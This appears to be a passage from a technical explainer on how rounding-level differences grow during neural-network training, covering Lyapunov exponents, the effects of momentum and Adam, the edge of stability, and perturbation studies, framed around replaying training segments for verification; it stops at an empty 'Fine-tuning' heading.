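The valleys are at −1 and 1, with a hilltop at 0, and the curvature is $3w^2 - 1$. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step multiplies a small gap by about 1.1 near the hilltop and by about 0.8 near the bottom of either valley. Suppose one run starts at 5 × 10⁻⁹ and the other at −5 × 10⁻⁹. For the first 150 steps both stay near the hilltop, and the finite-time exponent is about ln 1.1, or 0.095. After about 220 steps one is close to 1 and the other close to −1. From then on, any further small change to either run would shrink, so the limiting exponent is ln 0.8, or about −0.22, even though the two runs stay in different valleys.

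A negative limiting exponent therefore means only that small changes made late enough will fade, so two runs may still end up different. For a verifier replaying a fixed number of steps, the relevant exponent is the finite-time one over those steps. In the two-valley example, the limiting exponent also depends on the learning rate. When the rate is above 1, even the valley bottoms repel nearby runs, and at some still higher rates Jiménez-González and colleagues found chaos, with a positive limiting exponent.

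A network has as many exponents as it has adjustable numbers. In *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg (2024) computed all nine for a network with six weights and three biases (constants added inside each unit). They followed nine small gaps and made them perpendicular again every 20 steps, because otherwise all nine would turn towards the fastest-growing direction. For two runs that differ by rounding, the largest exponent usually determines how fast they separate in the long run.

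### Products of changing matrices

Over $k$ steps without new noise, training multiplies the initial gap by the product of $k$ different matrices. The largest factor at any single step gives only an upper limit on the growth rate, because the direction in which gaps grow can change between steps. Suppose one step multiplies a gap by 1.2 in one direction and by 0.5 in the perpendicular one, while the next step does the reverse. Repeating either step would make most gaps grow by 20% each time, but alternating them shrinks every gap by 40% every two steps.

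The curvature in a given direction can also differ between batches. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that in a single direction the typical growth depends on the average of $\ln|1 - \eta h|$ over batches, not on the average curvature. For example, suppose half the batches have curvature 4 and half have −6, and the learning rate is 0.1. The average curvature is −1, so a gap would grow by 10% per step if every step used the average loss. But the two kinds of batch multiply the gap by 0.6 and 1.6, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. After 100 steps, the typical gap has shrunk to 13% of its original size.

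The root-mean-square gap, which counts large values heavily, grows by a factor of more than a hundred million in the same 100 steps. A few unusually bad sequences of batches account for nearly all of that growth. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) makes a corresponding point about minima, that training can have a high probability of converging to one that is unstable by the mean-square measure. In a replay, the prover and verifier use the same batches, so they get the same good or bad sequences, but these can vary from one segment to another. The average replay error over many segments may therefore be a poor guide to the error in an ordinary segment.

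If a run draws its batches independently and its weights stay fixed at values that fit every example perfectly, almost every sequence of batches gives the same limiting exponent. This follows from the Furstenberg–Kesten theorem, which Chemnitz and colleagues apply to training. An ordinary training run has moving weights, a changing learning rate and a finite number of steps, so the theorem does not give its growth rate, which has to be measured over the steps in question.

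### New noise at every step

So far the runs have had one initial difference. In a replay on other hardware they start from identical weights, and every step adds a little noise. If one direction has a constant factor $g$, repeated use of the gap equation gives

$$d_k = g^k d_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} g^{\,k-1-i}\, z_i$$

The first term is the old gap after $k$ steps of amplification. The second adds up the new noise from each step, amplified only over the remaining steps. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) has the same two-part formula for the expected squared distance from the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, with random gradient errors in place of rounding.

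Suppose that $d_0$ is zero and that the noise at each step is independent, averages zero and has a typical (root-mean-square) size $\sigma$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add on average:

$$\text{root-mean-square gap} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{g^{2k} - 1}{g^2 - 1}}$$

If $g$ is below 1, this levels off at $\sigma/\sqrt{1-g^2}$, because old noise fades as fast as new noise arrives. If $g$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $\sigma\sqrt{k}$. If $g$ is above 1, the gap soon grows as about $\sigma g^k/\sqrt{g^2-1}$. With $\sigma$ = 10⁻⁸, the three cases look like this:

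| $g$ | Gap after 100 steps | Gap after 1,000 steps | Main source of the gap at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | Last 100 steps (87% of the mean square) |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | All steps equally |
| 1.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | First 100 steps (86% of the mean square) |

After 100 steps the largest of these gaps is less than three times the smallest, but after 1,000 steps it is about 20,000 times the smallest. When $g$ is above 1, adding noise at every step has a relatively small effect. At $g$ = 1.01, a single error of 10⁻⁸ at the start grows to 2 × 10⁻⁴ in 1,000 steps. Adding an error of 10⁻⁸ at every step makes the result only seven times larger, the same as starting the single error about 200 steps earlier.

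A whole network has directions of all three kinds, and the squares of their gaps add. In a network with a million flat directions and ten in which the gap grows by 1% per step, each with the same noise of 10⁻⁸, the flat directions contribute a gap of 10⁻⁴ after 100 steps and the growing ones less than 10⁻⁶. The total gap therefore appears to grow only as $\sqrt{k}$. But the contribution of the growing directions catches up after about 700 steps, and by step 1,000 it is 15 times that of the flat ones. Extrapolating from a short test replay could therefore badly underestimate the error of a long one.

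The $\sqrt{k}$ rule also requires that errors at different steps aren't all in the same direction. If the two runs differ by a constant bias $b$ at every step, the errors don't cancel, and at $g$ = 1 the gap grows to $kb$ after $k$ steps. A bias of 10⁻⁸ gives a gap of 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 steps, about 30 times more than independent noise of that size. At $g$ = 1.01, the gap after 1,000 steps is 0.02 with the bias and 0.0015 with independent noise.

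Rounding errors are not perfectly independent. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared matrix products computed singly on a GPU with the same products computed in batches of 16. Over 10,000 trials with random matrices, the differences were correlated across the outputs of a product. This correlation affects which directions receive the most noise, but it does not by itself break the $\sqrt{k}$ rule, which depends on whether errors are correlated between steps. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) suggests that persistent errors may also be a concern. It traces a kind of repeated loss spike in long training runs to floating-point arithmetic and finds the underlying effect in large models too. A bias affects the gap only if the two runs don't share it, because machines that round every sum the same way will produce the same weights.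 A lasting bias between two machines is more likely if their chips or software consistently handle an operation differently.

### Where exponential growth ends

At $g$ = 1.02, the noise formula gives a gap of about 20 in a single direction after 1,000 steps, which is far more than most weights could plausibly move. The gap equation no longer applies by then, because it holds only while the gradient changes in proportion to the gap. That requires both runs to be in a region of nearly constant curvature. Once they are further apart, doubling the gap no longer doubles the difference between their next steps.

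Exponential growth must stop by the time the gap between two runs is as wide as the region that training explores. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, call the moment it stops the saturation time, and measure the growth rate only up to that point. Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with an unusually large learning rate of 10, and changed every starting weight by at most 10⁻⁸. The distance between the runs grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off.

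If a replay and the original run start from the same checkpoint and each ends a distance $M$ from it, they can be at most $2M$ apart, and will be about $1.4M$ apart if they moved in unrelated directions. This limit is small for a short segment, especially late in training, when the learning rate is small. A reproduction error near $1.4M$ would mean that the replay had moved in a direction unrelated to the original's, even if the error were small compared with the weights.

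The time to saturation depends only weakly on the initial gap. A gap takes about 1,850 steps to grow from 10⁻⁸ to 1 at $g$ = 1.01 and 930 at $g$ = 1.02. A starting gap a thousand times larger shortens this by about 700 steps in the first case and 350 in the second. In a training run of 49,000 steps, both gaps would saturate long before the end if such growth lasted. This may be why changing one bit had as much effect as a new seed in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers.

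Measured gaps do not always follow this course. Kwok and colleagues tracked the distance between original and perturbed copies of a 20-layer ResNet and found no exponential growth over the course of training. They leave the cause open. But their curves for perturbations of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable, whereas under the linear equation, a perturbation ten times larger would produce a gap ten times larger. This suggests that the runs left the linear regime early, perhaps after a burst of exponential growth too short to show on a plot of the whole run.

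### Momentum and Adam

With momentum, two runs can have identical weights and still separate, because their running totals of past gradients may differ. The gap then has two parts for every direction, $d$ for the weights and $u$ for the running total, and a step changes them as follows:

$$u_{t+1} = \mu u_t + h d_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta u_{t+1}$$

The long-run growth factors are the sizes of the two solutions of

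$$g^2 - (1 + \mu - \eta h)\,g + \mu = 0$$

Momentum raises the upper limit on curvature from $2/\eta$ to $(2 + 2\mu)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ for $\mu = 0.9$, so it prevents growth in some steep directions where plain gradient descent would cause it. Where the curvature is negative, momentum speeds growth up. If $\eta h$ is −0.001, the gap grows by 0.1% per step under plain gradient descent, or 2.7-fold over 1,000 steps. With $\mu = 0.9$, it grows by about 0.92% per step, or nearly 10,000-fold. Most of the extra growth comes from the larger effective step, since the running total adds up roughly ten gradients, and lowering the learning rate to compensate would remove most of it.

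Momentum also allows a gap to grow temporarily in a direction where it will eventually shrink. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\mu = 0.9$, a curvature of 30 is below the limit of 38, and the gap shrinks by about 5% per step in the long run. But if the runs start with equal running totals, the first step doubles the gap between their weights.

A second complication is that Adam, the update rule on which AdamW builds, divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. A curvature of 2 in a weight whose gradients are typically around 0.001 therefore acts like a curvature of 2,000. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, first analyse a "frozen" version of Adam in which these divisors stay fixed. The gap equation then has its usual form, with the rescaled curvature in place of $h$.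 At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the upper limit on the rescaled curvature is $38/\eta$. This is ten times the limit for ordinary momentum because Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) shows that rescaling alone leaves the limit on the rescaled curvature at $2/\eta$, and that averaging the gradients raises it by a factor of 19, to $38/\eta$. *Taming Curvature* (2026) uses the same figure for training transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

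In real Adam, the divisors depend on recent gradients, so they also differ between the runs, and the exact equation has an extra term for that difference. The equation is no longer linear, even on a simple bowl-shaped loss. In experiments that used all the data at every step, the largest rescaled curvature still settled close to the limit for frozen Adam, so the simpler version is a reasonable guide over short stretches. However, Cohen and colleagues found that the loss's own curvature could keep rising, because Adam could move into more sharply curved regions by adjusting its divisors.

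Adam can also make the noise much larger. On the first step, it divides each gradient by essentially its own size, so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, up or down. If a gradient is so close to zero that rounding determines its sign, the two runs can move that weight in opposite directions. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the resulting gap can reach 0.0006, more than a million times the last bit of a 32-bit weight near 0.0067. A replay from a later checkpoint largely avoids the problem if the prover has saved Adam's running averages, because the divisors then depend on many earlier batches.

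## Measured Lyapunov exponents and the effect of the learning rate

A process is chaotic in the technical sense if nearby trajectories keep separating exponentially even though the process stays within a limited region. The usual sign is a positive limiting Lyapunov exponent. Kong and Tao proved that gradient descent can be chaotic on certain artificial losses. The evidence for actual networks consists of finite-time exponents, mostly from the first few dozen steps of training.

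### Chaos on a rippled loss

Kong and Tao study losses that consist of a smooth valley with fine ripples on top. A simple example of a ripple is ε sin(w/ε), where ε is small. The ripples get shorter and narrower as ε shrinks, so they barely show on a plot of the loss. But their slope still reaches 1, and their curvature reaches 1/ε. Noise in the training data might give a network's loss this kind of structure.

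If the learning rate η is much smaller than ε, gradient descent settles in one of the many small dips. If η is larger than ε but still small enough for the smooth valley, each step jumps across many ripples, and the slope where it lands is effectively random. The run then never settles. Its positions spread over the valley in a fixed statistical distribution, as if each step included random noise, even though the procedure is deterministic. If η is too large even for the smooth valley, the run generally diverges.

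For a single weight, Kong and Tao prove that the middle range is chaotic if the ripples are fine enough. They also give an approximate formula for the exponent:

$$\Lambda \approx m + \ln\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}$$

The constant $m$ depends on the shape of the ripples and is the average of ln(ε × |curvature|). For a sine wave, $m$ is −ln 2, so a step multiplies a small gap by about η/(2ε), and the exponent turns positive near η = 2ε. At that learning rate, the ripples' maximum curvature, 1/ε, equals 2/η, the limit above which gradient descent overshoots.

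One of their simulations uses η = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The formula gives an exponent of 10.8 per step, so a gap grows about 50,000-fold in a single step. The gap equation fails once the gap is as wide as a ripple, which ends this growth. A gap of 10⁻¹⁵ reaches that width in two steps. After that, the two runs land on unrelated ripples and drift apart like random walks until the walls of the valley confine them.

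In a valley of the form ½w², with the same ripples and learning rate, each run would move around the bottom with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Two runs would stay in the same valley, typically 0.23 apart. This distance is roughly proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so the learning rate affects how far apart chaotic runs end up as well as how fast they separate.

The formula assumes that a run visits all parts of the ripples evenly, and the proof of chaos does not extend easily to many weights. As a more realistic test, Kong and Tao trained a network with 16 hidden units to predict the noise from an aircraft wing section. The run kept wandering at a learning rate of 0.02 and converged to a minimum at 0.0005. This fits the theory, but a real network's loss may not have ripples of one clear width, which would leave no value of ε to put into the formula.

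### Exponents in small networks

Danovski et al. and Jiménez-González et al. measured Lyapunov exponents directly. They took a random set of starting weights, made several copies in which every weight differed by at most 10⁻⁸, and trained them all. At each step they summed the absolute differences between a copy's weights and the original's, then averaged this distance over the copies. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic plot of the distance, and the line's slope is the exponent for that start. Averaging these exponents over many starts gives the exponent for the learning rate. Every step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch and the training involved no randomness.

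Danovski and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units and 83 parameters to sort irises into three species from four measurements of each flower. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss fell smoothly. The distance between copies of the network rose and fell irregularly, then crept upward, but did not grow exponentially. Starting distances from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻² all produced this pattern.

At a learning rate of 1, the network still learned, but its loss no longer fell steadily, and many starts showed a clear exponential phase within the first 200 steps. The average exponent was about 0.33 among the roughly 90% of the 500 starts that had a good exponential fit and an exponent above 0.05. This somewhat overestimates the average for all starts, which would be about 0.30 if the rest had exponents of zero. At a learning rate of 5, the network learned little, and its loss alternated between nearly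 periodic and irregular stretches.

Jiménez-González and colleagues used a larger network, with 64 hidden units and 50,890 parameters, to classify handwritten digits. The exponent turned positive at learning rates between 1 and 10. At 10 it averaged about 0.68 over 50 starts, which means the gap between two runs nearly doubled per step on average.

| Network | Learning rate | Exponent per step | Growth factor $g$ | Steps for a gap to grow from 10⁻⁸ to 1 |
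|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irises, 83 adjustable numbers | 0.01 | No exponential growth | – | – |
| Irises, 83 adjustable numbers | 1 | 0.33 | 1.39 | 56 |
| Digits, 50,890 adjustable numbers | 10 | 0.68 | 1.97 | 27 |

These rates are far higher than the one or two percent per step needed to explain the full effect of a one-bit change over a long training run. Over ten replayed steps, a verifier would see an initial gap grow about 27-fold at an exponent of 0.33 and about 900-fold at 0.68. Neither rate lasted, because the distance soon reached its maximum.

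The learning rate at which growth begins varies with the setup. In a preliminary test on 5,000 digit pictures, Danovski and colleagues saw exponential growth at learning rates from 0.1 to 5 in a network the same size as the later one but with a different activation function (the formula each hidden unit applies to its input). The starting weights matter too. Both studies mostly drew them with a standard deviation of 1, while the common practice of scaling by the number of inputs would give a standard deviation of about 1/28 for the first layer of the digit network. Such large weights push many hidden units to the flat ends of their range, where gradients are small. This probably helps explain why training worked even at a learning rate of 10.

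### Sensitivity and training speed

The digit network reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, which was also roughly where almost every start began to show exponential growth. Jiménez-González and colleagues conclude that brief chaos early in training helps the network explore different solutions. They found a similar pattern with other activation functions, a second hidden layer, weight decay and a small convolutional network. They also found it in a network with 789,258 adjustable numbers trained on CIFAR-10, though the target there was only 30% accuracy.

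Larger steps make training faster until they start to undo each other's progress, so the fastest learning rate would lie close to the onset of instability even if instability did nothing to help. The coincidence therefore doesn't show that chaos speeds up training. Gaps can also grow exponentially when training is slow. In the preliminary digit test of Danovski and colleagues, they did so at a learning rate of 1, where the loss fell slowly and steadily, so a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee that a replay will stay close to the original. Whatever the reason for the pattern, a trainer who tunes the learning rate for speed may well end up in the sensitive range.

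Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) studied what happens to the copies afterwards in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*. They represented the state of the digit network at each training step by a single number, chosen to preserve the distances between states as well as possible. At a learning rate of 10, the separation grew exponentially for some 20 to 30 steps, and at about the same time the copies' test accuracies stopped rising and falling together. The final values of this number for 25 copies of one start stayed close together at learning rates below about 7.5 and spread much more widely above it, so in this network small differences had more effect on where training ended when the learning rate was high.

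### Negative curvature and the Jacobian of training

Comparing copies measures growth only in the directions in which they differ. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, computed growth in all directions using the Jacobian of training, the matrix that converts any tiny change in the starting weights into the resulting change at step $t$. It is the product of the matrices $I - \eta H$ from the gap equation over all steps so far, and its stretching factors give the full set of finite-time exponents. The calculation requires the complete Hessian at every step, so they used a network with 20 hidden units and a small convolutional network, trained on low-resolution pictures of digits and clothing. Unlike the other two studies, they trained with random batches.

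The exponents were positive at the start and fell towards zero as training went on. Because the exponent is an average, it falls even if the gap only stops growing, so the fall does not mean that the early growth was undone. For example, a gap that grows 1,000-fold in the first 100 steps and then stays the same has an exponent of 0.069 at step 100 and 0.0007 at step 10,000.

The growth came almost entirely from negative curvature. For most of training, almost no direction had curvature above 2/η. Herrmann and colleagues removed the part of each update that lay in directions where gaps would grow. The networks got stuck at much lower accuracy, and starting the removal later in training also slowed learning from that point on. Removing the parts in directions of positive curvature instead did little harm.

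This suggests that a trainer can't get rid of amplification just by avoiding the directions that cause it. But the test removes the network's movement along those directions as well as the amplification, so it shows only that the network needs to move where the loss curves downward during training. It doesn't rule out a method that allows this movement without amplifying differences.

They also tracked actual copies, with a total starting difference of 0.1. In the main experiments, the distance between them rose to about 1, compared with about 6.4 for independently initialised networks. It kept rising slowly after the networks reached their best accuracy, and a combination of steady drift and a random walk fitted the curve well. Smaller starting differences behaved more randomly, probably because of numerical error. The curve for a difference of 0.1 therefore can't simply be scaled down to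 the size of a rounding error. At that size, new noise at each step may matter more than the starting difference.

The largest exponent can be measured by following one direction and multiplying it by the Hessian at each step, which a computer can do without building the full Hessian or Jacobian. Herrmann and colleagues point out that this gives an upper limit on how far small differences can spread from a single training run. A verifier might be able to use this to estimate the growth over a particular segment.

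### What the edge of stability suggests about growth

The sharpness tends to hover at or just above 2/η, a behavior Cohen and colleagues call the edge of stability. The reason for the hovering suggests that $g$ does not stay above 1 for most of training, though the hovering alone might seem to imply that it does.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, explains it with a two-variable model taken from earlier work. Let $q$ be the run's displacement from the valley floor in the steepest direction, and $h$ the curvature there:

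$$q_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h_t)\,q_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\,(a - b\,q_t^2)$$

Training steadily raises the curvature $h$ at a rate set by $a$. When $h$ passes 2/η, the run swings from one side of the valley to the other with growing amplitude. Large swings carry it to where the valley is less steep, and $b$ sets the strength of this effect. The curvature then falls below 2/η, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again.

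The factor $1 - \eta h$ also multiplies a small gap between two runs in that direction. If the swings neither vanish nor grow without limit, the average logarithm of this factor must be close to zero. The gap should then grow in bursts and shrink in between, with an average $g$ near 1. This inference is rough because two runs that swing differently also develop different curvatures, which the factor does not account for. It also does not cover directions of negative curvature.

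A real network can have several steep directions. In a small transformer training at the edge of stability, Farid found two to six directions whose curvatures exceeded 2/η by 5% to 14%, which correspond to growth factors of 1.10 to 1.28 per step. A gap that stayed in a direction with a factor of 1.10 would grow about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. But the steepest directions changed order at every step, and the curvature along the actual training step was equal to 2/η. A gap probably doesn't stay in the fastest-growing direction for long, so these factors are better read as upper limits than as estimates of $g$.

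Curvature above 2/η at a minimum does not always cause chaos. The loss with two valleys, at −1 and 1, has a curvature of 2 at both minima. At a learning rate of 1.1, a small gap between two runs at a minimum grows by 20% per step. But a run that starts near the minimum moves away and settles into alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12. The gap between two such runs is multiplied by −0.09 at the first point and by −2.01 at the second, so it shrinks to 18% of its size every two steps. According to Farid, the run still follows a short repeating cycle up to a learning rate of about 1.29, and above about 1.31 it has no cycle of 64 steps or fewer.

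Even in the stable case, a tiny difference can have a lasting effect. If one run starts just above 1 and the other just below, they can settle into the same cycle but in opposite phase. One is then at 0.81 whenever the other is at 1.12, so they stay 0.30 apart even though the exponent is negative.

In the digit network of Jiménez-González and colleagues, differences grew exponentially in the first few dozen steps, before the sharpness settled near 2/η. Hovering at the edge of stability therefore can't have caused that growth. The edge of stability also doesn't conflict with the lack of exponential growth that Kwok and colleagues found in their ResNet.

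### Exponents as a test of minima

Theorists also use Lyapunov exponents to determine whether training with random batches can settle at a particular point. They keep the weights fixed at that point, instead of following a run through training, and multiply the matrices $I - \eta H$ for a long random sequence of batches. Ziyin and colleagues show that, in this linear approximation, training converges to the point with a probability approaching 1 exactly when the largest exponent is negative.

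Chemnitz and colleagues review a theorem that goes beyond the approximation. It covers only minima that fit every training example perfectly, because at any other minimum individual batches have nonzero gradients that keep pushing the weights away. If the exponent is negative, training from some starting points near the minimum has a chance of staying close and converging to it or to a neighbouring solution, but if the exponent is positive, it has no such chance. The theorem also requires technical conditions that typical minima meet.

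In this use, a higher learning rate can lower the exponent. In the earlier example, half the batches have curvature 4 in some direction and half have −6, so on average the loss curves downward. The exponent changes sign twice as the learning rate rises:

| Learning rate | Factors for the two kinds of batch | Product | Exponent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 and 1.3 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 and 1.6 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
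| 0.4 | −0.6 and 3.4 | −2.04 | 0.36 |

At the middle rate, training can get stuck at a point that isn't a minimum. Ziyin and colleagues found the same sequence in a small matrix factorisation problem, where a low learning rate let the run escape such a point and learn, a higher one kept it stuck there, and a very high one made it unstable.

A negative exponent at the end of training does not indicate how far two runs separated earlier, as in the two-valley example. So a prover who shows that the finished model sits at a stable minimum has not shown that earlier segments will replay closely.

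The exponent in the theorem also leaves out the flat directions along the surface of perfect solutions, where gaps between runs stay the same size. Runs can converge to different points on this surface even when all of those points are stable. Symmetries, such as the freedom to swap hidden units, confine some runs to a smaller set of weights. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) cites numerical evidence that training can be chaotic within such sets. Differences between runs could then keep growing inside the set while any difference that points out of it fades.

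For a replay late in training, a negative exponent therefore implies at most that some differences will shrink. Danovski and colleagues slightly changed the weights of their iris network after 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Most of the gaps stayed the same or shrank slowly, and a few grew.

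## Sensitivity at different stages of training and fine-tuning

Finding out when a network becomes less sensitive requires making the same change at many different points in training, not just once late in training as with the iris network, and finishing the run each time. Kwok and colleagues ran this experiment on image classifiers trained from scratch and on several pre-trained models.

### Copying a network partway through training

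The method grew out of earlier work on random batches. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network partway, copied it, and trained the two copies to the end on differently shuffled and cropped pictures. Copies made at the start usually ended with a region of high error between them, while copies made later did not. The change came after 2,000 of 63,000 steps, or 3% of training, for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, after 1.5% for a VGG-16, and after about 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning*, also found a short unstable phase, after which a linear approximation describes training fairly well.

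In both studies the copies kept receiving different batches until the end, so the results mix the amplification of old differences with the addition of new ones. Kwok and colleagues separated the two by changing one copy only once:

1. Train a network to step $t$.
2. Copy it and add a perturbation to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same crops and flips, and repeatable arithmetic.
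4. Compare the finished networks.

Without a perturbation, the two copies were identical after training, so any final difference comes from the perturbation and how training changed it.

The main test network was a ResNet-20 with about a million weights. It trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps and reached an accuracy of about 89%. The learning rate rose to 0.1 over the first 500 steps (the warm-up) and then fell steadily. The perturbations came at the start or after 125 steps (0.5% of training), 500 steps (2%), 2,500 steps (10%) or 12,500 steps (50%).

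Kwok and colleagues measure a perturbation relative to the starting weights, so a 1% perturbation has a norm equal to 1% of the starting weights' typical norm. They used batch perturbations, which point in the direction of one extra training step on newly sampled images, and Gaussian perturbations, which add an independent random number to every weight. The Gaussian perturbations match the usual scale of each layer but otherwise have no preferred direction.

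### Four measures of difference

The simplest measure of how far two training runs have diverged is the weight distance, which is the length of the difference between their weight vectors. It is a poor guide to behaviour, because two networks whose weights are far apart can compute nearly the same function.

The loss barrier tests whether the two networks lie in the same valley. Take the straight line between their weights $w$ and $w'$, compute the loss at points along it, and compare each value with what it would be if the loss changed evenly from one end to the other:

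$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big[\, L(\alpha w + (1-\alpha) w') - \alpha L(w) - (1-\alpha) L(w') \,\big]$$

In the one-weight example with valleys at −1 and 1, the loss is −0.25 at the bottom of both valleys and 0 on the hilltop between them, so the barrier is 0.25. Two runs that end in the same valley have no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues computed the training loss at 11 evenly spaced points. Frankle and colleagues measured classification error at 30 points and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

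When a barrier is large, its exact height matters less than its presence. A classifier that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. If a barrier is well above that, the networks in between assign high probability to wrong classes, but this doesn't make the two endpoint networks any more different from each other.

A barrier can also arise merely because the two copies have their hidden units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues used a matching algorithm to reorder one copy's units, to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, and measured the barrier again. If the barrier disappears, the copies differed mainly in the order of their units. If it remains, either the copies compute different functions or the algorithm missed a better ordering.

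The fourth measure, angular CKA, compares the networks' internal representations. The researchers fed 1,000 pictures to both networks and recorded the output of the last block of layers. For each network, they calculated how similar these outputs were for every pair of pictures, then compared the two sets of similarities. The result is an angle from 0 for matching representations to π/2 for unrelated ones.

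### How quickly sensitivity falls

A 0.01% perturbation at initialisation produced a large barrier at the end of training. Kwok and colleagues then perturbed fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight by about 0.01% of its typical starting size still produced a barrier. That change is roughly a thousand times larger than the last-bit change Summers and Dinneen made, but Kwok and colleagues say it is well below hardware noise.

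By step 125, the same perturbations led to much lower barriers. Sensitivity kept falling, and halfway through training only perturbations of about 10% produced a barrier. The smallest perturbation that produced a barrier was then at least a thousand times larger than at the start.

The network seems to become less sensitive early on because of the state it reaches after a little training. A late perturbation also has fewer steps in which to grow, and the learning rate is lower by then, but neither fact explains the early drop, because at step 125 over 99% of the training was still to come and the learning rate was still rising. Frankle and colleagues tested the effect of remaining time directly in their own experiment. They trained the copies for the full number of steps no matter when in training they made them, restarting the learning rate schedule each time, and the barriers were indistinguishable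 from those in the ordinary test.

The direction of a perturbation matters more later in training. At initialisation, both Gaussian and batch perturbations produced high barriers, but later Gaussian perturbations produced lower barriers than batch perturbations of the same size. This would make sense if perturbations grew in only a few directions late in training, because a random change to a million weights has only a small component along each of them. It is unclear which kind of perturbation rounding resembles. Rounding errors affect all the weights, as Gaussian noise does, but they arise in the calculation of gradients and may be larger where the gradients are large.

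The copies seem to differ in more than the order of their units. Matching the units did not lower the barriers, although similar algorithms do lower them somewhat for networks with different starting weights. In an earlier workshop version, Kwok and colleagues conjectured that a network's sensitivity is linked to how easily its units can be swapped with those of another network. In the full study, the share of units the algorithm left in place was only weakly related to the barrier. Angular CKA also rose with earlier and larger perturbations. Averaging the outputs of two copies gave higher accuracy when their representations differed more, but accuracy varied by only about one percentage point overall.

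Sensitivity does not fall steadily in every kind of training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) perturbed a small language model at ten points in a 5,000-step run and continued each pair of runs for 200 steps on the same data. After a tiny change at step 2,000, the next updates of the two runs differed by 96% of an update's length, compared with only 4% after the same change at step 4,000. In repeats with other seeds, the most sensitive point according to their score was step 1,500 or 3,500. The early drop in sensitivity in image classifiers therefore does not establish that every run becomes insensitive to small changes after the first few per cent of training.

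### Training settings that change sensitivity

Kwok and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with several changes to the recipe. All the versions reached an accuracy of 88% to 90%.

| Change to the standard recipe | Effect on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Warm-up over 20% of training instead of 2% | Lower |
| Fewer but wider layers (ResNet-8) | Lower, the largest improvement from one change |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | Higher |
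| Batches of 512 pictures instead of 128 | Lower in the main text, higher in the appendix |
| Weight decay | Higher in the main text, slightly lower in the appendix |

The gap equation suggests why a long warm-up helps. In a direction of negative curvature, the logarithm of a gap's growth is roughly proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far. Over the first 125 steps, that sum is about 1.6 with the standard warm-up and 0.16 with the longer one. With plain gradient steps and a curvature of −1, a gap would grow nearly fivefold in the first case and by 17% in the second. A long warm-up also slows learning, so the network may stay in its sensitive early state for longer, but the measurements show a net benefit.

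Kwok and colleagues suggest a different reason for the wide, shallow network's lower sensitivity. Very wide networks behave more like linear models during training, in which small differences don't grow into different solutions. Combining this network with the longer warm-up lowered sensitivity further than either change alone, but did not remove the barriers that followed a perturbation at initialisation.

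Training was much more sensitive with AdamW. In Kwok and colleagues' plots, its barriers reach around 20, compared with around 4 for the standard recipe, and the copies also ended further apart in weights. But the comparison uses only one learning rate for each method, 0.003 for AdamW and 0.1 for gradient descent, and the two rates are not equivalent. A lower rate might have made AdamW less sensitive, so the result may not extend beyond this recipe to AdamW in general.

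Kwok and colleagues give contradictory accounts of batch size and weight decay. According to their main text and conference poster, larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it. Their appendix reports higher barriers with larger batches and slightly more stability with weight decay, especially just after initialisation. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş and colleagues, 2023) provides some outside support for the main text on batch size, since it found that larger batches made networks more stable to training noise. But Kwok and colleagues' large-batch runs also had only 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, which could have changed the result in either direction. A verifier shouldn't rely on batch size or weight decay to predict how sensitive a run will be.

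### Fine-tuning

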